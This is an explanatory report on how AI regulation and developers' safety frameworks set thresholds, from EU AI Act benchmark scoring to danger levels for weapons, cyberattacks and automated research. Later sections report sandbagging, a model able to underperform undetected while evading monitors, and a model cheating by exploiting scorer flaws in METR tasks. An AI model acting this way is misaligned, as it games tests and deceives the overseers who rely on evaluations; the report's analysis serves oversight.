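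A trigger based on a company's spending would also avoid the question of when a modified model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. A company might try to avoid the trigger by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but American banking and labour law already has tests for treating connected companies as one. A company covered by the trigger would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in its systems, and again before decisions likely to increase those abilities or the risk of severe harm.

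If efficiency gains let a small company like the start-up in the table build a dangerous model, a $1 billion threshold will not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer for dangerous models that are well behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear first at those companies.

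California's SB 53 already moves partly in this direction, since its heavier duties depend on the developer's revenue as well as on compute. But a revenue test and a research spending test can cover different companies. A new company that spends $2 billion on research but sells nothing would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's condition and avoid SB 53's heavier duties. An established company with large sales and a modest research budget could face those duties without meeting the condition.

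Even a law about companies has to specify what kind of research it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording refers to "advanced artificial intelligence models" with reasoning abilities comparable to a human's, and a company that spends $1 billion on different kinds of software could dispute how much of that spending counts. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests adding compute thresholds to policies that use broad terms such as "advanced systems". It also notes that courts and regulators might treat training compute as a proxy for risk under existing law, even if no statute mentions a number.

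## Testing for "high-impact capabilities" with benchmarks

A regulator worried about small, capable models that fall below a compute threshold could test what models can do. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but Article 51(1), in the European Commission's online text, also calls for evaluating these capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Act does not name a benchmark or set a passing score.

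Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) developed one way to do this in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, which published it in the same collection as Erben and colleagues' study of compute thresholds. The Joint Research Centre (2025) expects the collection to inform regulatory work under the Act, but the studies do not represent the Commission's position. Hobbhahn and colleagues claim only to measure whether a model is among the most capable, and leave open whether regulators should use the result to classify it as a systemic-risk model.

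### From four test scores to one number

The method starts with a basket of benchmarks. Each should be widely accepted and publicly available, and should either test general abilities or add a skill that the others don't test. It should also require few resources to run, defined in the study as roughly $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's time. It must not be saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them.

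| Suggested benchmark | What it tests | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge, with ten possible answers per question | Yes |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes | Yes |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest of five levels of mathematics problems | Yes |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 of its 500 tasks) | Fixing faults in real software | No |
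| MLE-bench (a "lite" version) | Machine-learning engineering | No |

Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the first four benchmarks on 33 models and combined the results using principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. If there were only two benchmarks, plotting each model as a point would produce a long, thin cloud running from weak models at the bottom left to strong ones at the top right. The first principal component is the line along the cloud's greatest length, and a model's position on that line is a single number that preserves as much as possible of the differences between models. The same calculation works with four benchmarks, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the resulting number as general capability.

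They first standardise the scores, so that a benchmark with widely varying results doesn't dominate:

Score = Σ cᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

For each benchmark, x is the model's result, m is the average result of the 33 models, s is the spread of their results, and c is the weight that the first principal component gives to that benchmark. A model with average results on everything scores 0. Collecting the constants gives a formula that a provider can fill in for any new model, with each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1:

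Score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier mainly because the models' results vary less on it. After standardisation, each benchmark contributes about a quarter of the total weight.

The regulator then chooses a reference model that it considers borderline and uses that model's score as the threshold. The study uses GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and which scores 0.99, but describes this choice as arbitrary and leaves the actual choice to the enforcement authority. Officials therefore still have to decide how many of the ranked models count as "the most advanced".

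### Two models that change sides

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, scores above the illustrative threshold, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scores below it. Classifying them by training compute would reverse their positions. The compute comparison applies the architecture-based formula, 6 × P × D, to figures the developers published, and is not in the study. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

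| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5% | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| GPQA-diamond | 43.9% | 55.1% | 35.9% |
| MATH-level-5 | 47.6% | 66.2% | 45.2% |
| HumanEval | 90.2% | 88.4% | 82.9% |
| Combined score | 0.99 | 1.83 | 0.52 |
| Position against GPT-4o's score | Sets the threshold | Above | Below |
| Estimated training compute | Not published | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
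| Position against 10^25 | Unknown | Below | Above |

For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives 3.27 × 0.551 + 2.60 × 0.763 + 2.30 × 0.662 + 1.98 × 0.884 − 5.25, or 1.81. The study reports 1.83 because it uses unrounded weights. About 85 percent of DeepSeek-V3's lead over Llama comes from the science and mathematics questions. On MMLU-Pro, the two models are only three percentage points apart.

DeepSeek-V3 outscored Llama with less than a tenth of the training compute, which supports the criticism that compute thresholds miss efficient models. The example also shows how a provider in Meta's position could use benchmark results to contest the presumption of high-impact capabilities. But both results depend on which reference model sets the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice. Neither is in their table,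 but o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, scores 2.79. If that score were the threshold, DeepSeek-V3 would also fall below it, and only 2 of the 33 models would reach it, compared with 9 at GPT-4o's level.

The choice of statistical method matters much less. A plain average of the four results puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a simplified version with equal or expert-chosen weights, which they think would lose very little accuracy. It would also be easier to explain to a court.

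Any weighted sum lets a model make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. The same problem arises in another JRC study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which covers how to test whether a model is general-purpose. It proposes measuring four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Its procedure labels test questions by how much of each ability they demand, and uses human performance as a comparison.

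Burden and colleagues consider several ways of combining the four results. Suppose a model scores 0.9 in three areas and 0.1 in the fourth. The ordinary average is 0.70, the geometric mean is 0.52 and the harmonic mean is 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the model counts as general-purpose under the first two methods but not under the third. A formula that penalises weak areas fits the phrase "a wide range of distinct tasks" better, but it can exclude a model that is dangerously good at most things. They set no numerical threshold and recommend no single formula.

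### When the test procedure decides the result

DeepSeek-R1 comes from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, with further training to make it reason at length. It scored −2.66, almost 4.5 points below V3, because it kept running out of tokens before answering. It got 7 percent on GPQA-diamond, where guessing among the four options would get about 25 percent. A regulator who relied on this result would have ranked one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025 below an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama.

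Hobbhahn and colleagues describe R1 as a known failure and warn that there may be others. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, looks like one, because it scored 80.5 percent on HumanEval but less than 3 percent on each of the other three benchmarks. Some results may also be too high. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3 percent on MATH-level-5, slightly above o1-preview. This may be one of the few missing results that the researchers filled in with statistical estimates, which are not marked in the table. Entries like these affect every model's score, because the averages, spreads and weights are calculated from all 33 models. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the table as a demonstration and say that a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

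Under the proposed instructions for the four tests, the model reasons in steps before answering, sees no worked examples, and uses a fixed setting for randomness. Testers average three runs on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro, which they run once. The instructions don't specify a token limit, even though the limit decided R1's result. A regulator would have to set one high enough for models that reason at length, and probably raise it as models reason for longer.

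Hobbhahn and colleagues also tested how much the ranking changed when they added random noise to the results or left out some benchmarks or models. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree about every pair of models and near 0 when they are unrelated. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points gave a tau of 0.97, so about 9 of the 528 pairs changed order. Leaving out any single benchmark gave a tau between 0.91 and 0.93.

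The overall ranking is therefore stable, but only changes across the threshold have legal consequences. Noise of 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark typically moves a combined score by about 0.13. Mistral Large is 0.05 below GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B is 0.12 above it, so repeating the tests under slightly different conditions could move either model to the other side of GPT-4o. A regulator could allow for this by setting a margin of error around the threshold and considering other evidence for models that fall within it.

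### Cheaper testing and deliberate failure

Testing every model on every benchmark would waste money, so Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in tiers. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The next tier requires 40 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45 percent on MATH-level-5. Only models that pass both tiers take the remaining tests and receive a combined score. Hobbhahn and colleagues give these percentages only as illustrations.

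In the study's data, MMLU-Pro alone would remove 19 of the 33 models, and none of the nine at or above GPT-4o's combined score would drop out at either tier. The screening would save a lot of work without changing the outcome, at least among models that were tested properly. DeepSeek-R1 would fail at the first tier. The wording of the second tier doesn't make clear whether a model must miss both percentages or only one to drop out. Llama 3.1 405B scored 35.9 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45.2 percent on MATH-level-5, so it would drop out only if missing one is enough.

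A provider that wants to avoid the systemic-risk duties has a reason to score low on benchmarks. It could train the model to fail particular questions, a practice known as sandbagging, or run the tests in a way that doesn't show the model's full ability. A model just above the threshold needs only a small drop to fall below it. Qwen2.5-72B would fall below GPT-4o's score if it lost about 3.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond alone, while DeepSeek-V3 would have to lose more than 25.

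Hobbhahn and colleagues propose banning providers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could expose violations. If the regulator uses the methods the provider says it used and gets substantially better results, the regulator's results would count. The regulator could also keep some questions secret.

They also expect reputation to help, because customers would see a low score as a sign of a poor model. This deterrent only works if customers see the same score as the regulator. Companies often publish results from more elaborate set-ups, such as choosing the best of eight answers after showing the model 32 examples. A provider could advertise that result and report a much lower one from the official procedure, and the difference in set-up would seem to explain the gap. The regulator's power to repeat the tests is therefore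 a more reliable safeguard, provided the regulator has the staff and access to do so.

### Benchmarks that stop working

The proposal calls for reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. They wrote that MMLU-Pro, one of the four benchmarks in their example, might be almost saturated, and that HumanEval, another of the four, might no longer distinguish between leading models as of May 2025. In their table, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97 percent on HumanEval and 95 percent on MATH-level-5.

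Saturation is a particular problem for a relative definition. The highest possible score under the formula is 4.90, and a model that got 95 percent on all four benchmarks would score 4.39. Once the leading models are all in that range, small differences in their scores are weak evidence of which are the most advanced. The benchmarks could still show whether a new model matches GPT-4o, but the Act requires a comparison with the current leading models.

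SWE-bench Verified failed for other reasons. On 23 February 2026, four months after the JRC published the proposal, OpenAI released an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4 percent had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions.

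That is about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent. In a random sample of 50 tasks, the size Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, about 8 would be flawed. If no honest solution could pass those tests, the ceiling would be near 84 percent, and the leading models could stop improving there without meeting the definition of saturation. The proposal partly addresses this by letting the regulator lower a benchmark's ceiling when some of its answers are wrong. But someone has to find the errors first, and the company that found these makes models that the test would help to classify.

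The other finding is harder to deal with, because the proposed ban covers only deliberate training on test questions, and a developer can collect public questions and solutions by accident with the rest of its training data. Publishing the questions lets providers test themselves and lets outsiders check the results, but it also makes this contamination more likely. Hobbhahn and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that the regulator could run hidden benchmarks through an online interface. Providers would then have to trust questions they couldn't inspect, and flawed test cases might go uncorrected for longer.

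A review every six months would probably have removed SWE-bench Verified soon after the audit. But the law could slow this down, because under Article 51(3) the Commission supplements benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, and drafting one takes more work than editing a technical document.

### Whether the questions test for risk

A test can identify the most advanced models without showing much about what they might do. According to *Recital 111* of the AI Act's preamble, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, benchmarks for high-impact capabilities should also be "strong predictors" of systemic risk. None of the four tests in the worked example measures whether a model would help someone attack a power grid or would resist being shut down.

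*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) examined how far popular benchmarks cover such risks. It used the categories in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which details how providers can meet their duties under the Act. The Code lists 13 capabilities, such as offensive cyber ability, and 9 propensities, or tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. The paper compared these with 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. It excluded coding and mathematics benchmarks as having little direct relevance to safety, although such tests make up half of the JRC's worked example.

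On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance. A question could belong to several categories. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research on its own. The researchers then grouped the categories under the Code's four main systemic risks.

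| Systemic risk | Questions counted | Share of 194,955 | Questions on the most direct capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of such threats |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber ability |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research; 5 on autonomy |

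The 88.2 percent for manipulation is misleading, because only 0.3 percent of all the questions directly test the ability to manipulate people. Most of the 88.2 percent comes from counting ordinary factual questions as tests of hallucination, and hallucination as a component of manipulation. Prandi and colleagues linked hallucination to manipulation themselves, because the Code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities belong to which risk. They also added up the categories, so a question with two labels counts twice.

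The totals depend heavily on MMLU, which supplies 115,700 of the questions. Its test set has only about 14,000, so the larger number appears to include the auxiliary training material that comes with the benchmark. This inflates the raw counts, but it doesn't explain why some categories have no questions.

Prandi and colleagues used a language model to label the questions. To choose the model, they had experts label a sample of 597 questions, then compared the labels from three models with the experts' labels. They chose the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Gemini's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

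The agreement is good overall, but it is weak evidence for the rarest categories. If only 17 questions in the collection concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the comparison can't show how many such questions Gemini missed. If Gemini consistently misses one kind of question, classifying all 194,955 questions would not correct the error. But Gemini would have had to miss thousands of questions to change the overall result, which is unlikely for benchmarks that mostly test school subjects, common sense and social bias.

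The six benchmarks also don't cover all the testing that developers do. Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that appear in companies' public documents, plus a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, and acknowledge that companies commission more specialised and often confidential tests. Their results are therefore a reason not to treat a standard set of published scores as evidence of safety, but they don't show that nobody tests for the missing dangers.

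In another JRC study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models*, Vanschoren (2025) suggests adding tests for harmful behaviour to the test of general ability. He argues that a model well behind the leading models can still help someone carry out a cyberattack, and that its general scores might not reveal this. But he considers many safety benchmarks immature and narrow. Tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an especially early stage.

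To limit costs, Vanschoren would give every model a cheap test of general ability and a quick check for signs of manipulation or loss of control. More expensive safety tests would follow only for models that crossed the capability threshold, raised concerns in the quick check or were meant for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis. A mediocre chatbot with unusual knowledge of biological weapons could therefore go without the later tests, even though he uses such models to argue for safety benchmarks. Adding a short check for dangerous knowledge to the first stage would make this less likely.

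### The other criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. *Annex XIII* (2024) lists what it must take into account:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related signs such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
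- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its impact on the EU market through its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model
- the number of registered end-users

Only the presumption about business users has a numerical threshold, and the Annex doesn't say how much weight each item carries. The Annex therefore works as a standard that the Commission applies case by case. The AI Act Service Desk says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so a model that does only moderately well on written questions but works effectively as an agent could qualify.

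Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, explain why a model's reach (its number of users) might matter even if the model isn't especially capable. If a popular chatbot consistently presents one side of a political question, the effect on each user may be tiny, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion. They think reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but its risks are almost certainly materialising already.

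They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot but not people who read an article the chatbot wrote, because counting readers would put almost every internet user within reach of every major model. Each month, companies that offer access to a model would report how many registered users had sent it more than a set number of requests. If people can use the model without registering, the company would count IP addresses.

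Programmatic access makes users harder to count, because one customer may run an application for many people. If a developer sells access to a company whose app has 2 million users, the developer sees only one user. Under the proposal, the app company would also report its 2 million users, and the regulator would add the two figures. The total would count people twice if they used the same model through different services, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

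They reject easier measures such as download counts, online searches and press coverage, because these track a model's popularity, not its monthly users in the EU. Surveys would also fail, since most people don't know which version of a model they are using. But counting each version separately can keep a chatbot below a threshold that its total users exceed. If a chatbot's 6 million users are split equally among three versions, each version has only 2 million, which is below a threshold of 3 million.

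Nobody has the data to set such a threshold yet. Röttger and colleagues expect that companies would have to report once they have thousands of users, but that reach would count towards systemic risk only once a model has millions. They suggest collecting reports for several months before fixing either number. They don't settle whether the Act lets the Commission demand these reports.

The legal basis for designating a model because of its reach is also uncertain. Recital 111 treats significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and Annex XIII includes it among the criteria. But the Act's definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which a popular but mediocre chatbot lacks. If the Commission designated such a chatbot, some of the resulting duties would not suit its risks. For example, protecting the model against theft would not reduce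 political bias, though Röttger and colleagues think the duties to assess and document risks could address it.

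## Danger thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

General benchmarks contain few questions about weapons, hacking or escaping human control. The companies that build the leading models test for these abilities themselves, under safety frameworks they wrote. A framework sets capability thresholds and lists what the company must do before it develops or releases a model that crosses one. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate mitigation. They also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025).

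OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) show how far companies have got in making danger thresholds measurable.

### From a threat to a decision

OpenAI first decides which dangers to track. A model's ability must plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The ability must also be measurable. The harm must not have been possible with the tools of about 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement currently qualify. Raman and colleagues object that lists like this neglect harms that build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination.

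The company next describes who would cause the harm and how. One scenario might be a small group with some college science that wants to make a known pathogen. The company breaks the project into stages and asks where such a group would normally fail. If novices can't work out why an experiment went wrong, the company watches for troubleshooting ability, which it could test with questions about failed experiments, scored against experts' answers. Staff then compare the model's score with a level they chose beforehand. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

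Koessler and colleagues would derive the threshold for a model's ability from an explicit limit on risk. In an invented example, 20 groups a year attempt an attack and 1 percent succeed, which gives 0.2 successful attacks a year. If society will accept at most 0.1 more, the success rate can rise to 1.5 percent, so a model reaches the threshold when it makes groups one and a half times as likely to succeed. None of the three frameworks includes a calculation of this kind. Both the number of attempts and the success rate would be guesses.

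### Three versions of the same thresholds

The companies worry about similar dangers but word their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the table lists them as they stood in September 2025.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
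| New chemical or biological weapons | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production work without human intervention | Replaces the rare specialist a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack, by itself | No separate threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
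| Automated AI research | High: equals giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Replaces all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates any of the company's AI research teams |

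Most of these thresholds depend on a word such as "meaningful", "significantly" or "substantially". This makes them closer to what legal theory calls standards than to rules, although companies often present them as clear lines.

The word "counterfactual" leaves open what to compare the model with. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of novices would succeed with the tools of 2021, 4 percent with last year's models and 5 percent with a new one. The new model makes success 2.5 times as likely by the first comparison and 1.25 times as likely by the second. A company that always compared a model with its predecessor could release five in a row, each raising the success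 rate by a factor of 1.25, without ever reporting the total threefold increase. Fixed base years avoid this problem. Raman and colleagues likewise tell developers to choose a suitable base case before they call an increase in risk "minimal" or "substantial".

The amount of harm required also varies, even within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents its compliance with Californian and European law, uses California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and covers the statutory definitions in separate documents. For new biological weapons, it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19.

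### Why a low score tells more than a high one

Developers release models often, so they begin with inexpensive automated tests. OpenAI explains that some of these can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't establish that it has. This is because each test covers some, but not all, of what a dangerous model would need. For example, a model probably has to be able to explain a failed experiment to guide a novice through a whole project, but even a perfect explanation may be little use to someone with no lab experience.

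Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and the test is easy enough that all 10 score high, along with 45 of the harmless ones. Every model with a low score is then safe, but only 10 of the 55 with a high score (18 percent) are dangerous. To find out which ones, the company needs slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert red-teaming or trials with real people.

The reasoning fails if a dangerous model can get a low score. If three of the ten dangerous models scored low because the testers had not brought out their full ability, 6 percent of the low scorers would be dangerous. Anthropic (2026) records in the published history of its policy that some of its early evaluations lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason in steps or choosing the best of several answers. It judged the resulting risk to be low. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation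 as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better methods.

A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model, reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. This weakens any conclusion drawn from a low score, though it doesn't mean that Astra hid its abilities in ordinary tests. The Preparedness Framework calls for elicitation that overcomes deliberate underperformance, or else a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

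Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for errors. Google DeepMind similarly uses "alert thresholds", which a model should reach some time before it reaches the critical level. For example, if a model became dangerous at a score of 70, better tools typically added 10 points after release, and measurements varied by 5 points, the alert threshold should be about 55.

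As models improve, they pass the quick, simple tests before conclusive evidence is ready, so a company has to choose a default. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Missing safeguards could contribute to a disaster, which is worse than delaying a product or annoying legitimate users with safeguards that weren't needed. In practice, the threshold is therefore lower than its wording suggests, and a company can announce that it is treating a model as "High" without anyone having shown that the model can do what "High" describes.

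The default is harder to use when the required ability is broad. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required one only for models above the threshold.

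### Testing novices in a laboratory

The most direct way to test whether a model helps novices is to give it to some novices and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

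The primary endpoint, fixed in advance, was completing the workflow. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the other group.

The trial had too few successes to estimate the models' effect precisely. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 in favour of the group with models. At the end favouring the models, they would nearly have doubled the success rate. The trial would have needed around 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6 percent.

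There were more successes to compare on the individual tasks. The group with language models did better on four of the five, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so language models may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. An analysis chosen after the fact is also weaker evidence than a planned one, because researchers can try several and report the most interesting.

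The estimate might qualify as "meaningful counterfactual assistance", but the interval includes both a harmful effect and a very large benefit, and OpenAI has set no figure for the term. The trial does show that good answers to biology questions don't translate directly into success in the lab, which is a reason to distrust high scores on question-based tests. It provides little evidence about current models, because the participants worked in the summer of 2025 and companies had released stronger models by the time the results appeared.

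### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

For computer tasks, researchers can skip the human volunteers and measure what a model does alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises this as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person. A simplified version of the curve METR fits is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

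P is the chance of success on a task of length t, H is the time horizon (the task length at which P is 1/2), and b determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. Thresholds for automated research and autonomous action concern long projects, so developers and outside evaluators look to the time horizon for evidence of whether a model has reached them.

In June 2026 METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that preceded Astra. In some runs the model cheated by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or the set-up to get the task marked as complete without doing the work as intended. The time horizon was 11 hours if METR counted these runs as failures, 71 hours if it scored them another way, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

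Invented numbers can show the effect. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails the other three.

| Treatment of cheating | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Leave out | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Count as success | 7 of 10 | 70% |

The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50 percent, so these tasks are beyond it under the first treatment and within it under the other two. The differences become very large for very capable models because few tasks are long enough to show where those models start to fail, so the fitted curve extends past the data. METR had already warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

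There is a case for each way of scoring the runs in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures makes sense if the question is whether a company could rely on the model for real work. But the model might have been able to do those tasks honestly, so this can underestimate its ability, which is the worse mistake in a safety test. Leaving the runs out is less neutral than it looks, because if the model cheats mostly on difficult tasks, it removes those tasks and inflates the result. If a framework put its threshold at a 40-hour working week, the developer's choice of scoring rule would determine whether GPT-5.6 Sol was well below it or far above it. The cheating is also itself evidence of danger, since a model that looks for ways around a scorer may look for ways around other controls.

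### Has AI research doubled its speed?

Models reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also covers "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects improvement in AI capabilities at twice the normal rate, and that automation could plausibly account for much of the increase.

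Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one. Suppose developers normally triple both their compute and the efficiency with which they use it each year, for a ninefold combined improvement. Two normal years would then bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so a year at double speed would also bring an 81-fold improvement, not an 18-fold one.

Readers noticed that the earlier wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it did not. The distinction matters because progress also depends on chips and on how long experiments take. If, say, progress grew only with the square root of researchers' productivity, Anthropic's staff would have to become four times as productive to double progress.

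To meet Anthropic's threshold, the new pace of progress must be twice the rate the company would otherwise expect and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models developed without much help from AI. Applying this threshold requires an index of general capability and a choice of which months to compare. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the technical report published with that model, Anthropic fitted a trend to an index built from many benchmarks and found that the slope had steepened. Anthropic attributed this to human research and relied heavily on its staff's experience that the model could not replace them.

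A hypothetical series of scores shows how much room for interpretation there is. Suppose the fastest earlier pace was 15 index points a year, so the threshold is 30. The company's best model scores 100 in January, 105 in May, 112 in September and 124 the following January.

| Period measured | Points gained | Annual rate | Compared with 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 months | 12 | 36 | 2.4 times |
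| Last 8 months | 19 | 28.5 | 1.9 times |
| Full year | 24 | 24 | 1.6 times |

The company exceeds the threshold only when measured over the shortest period. Using a longer period reduces the effect of one unusually good model but detects changes later, and the threshold is meant to warn of a process that could speed up quickly. Anthropic specifies a minimum length for the earlier comparison period but not for the new one.

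An assessor must also work out what caused the acceleration, because Anthropic's policy distinguishes automation from more staff, more compute and general gains in productivity. These factors usually grow together, and nobody can rerun the year without AI assistance for comparison. Deciding whether the 2× threshold has been met therefore requires a judgement about causes, even though the figure is precise.

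OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is more demanding: for several months, new generations of models must arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a research agent better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator would be met only after the company had already experienced several months of fivefold acceleration.

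### The decisions of 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its then-unreleased model Astra. Earlier models had reached only the High level. OpenAI continued testing but paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

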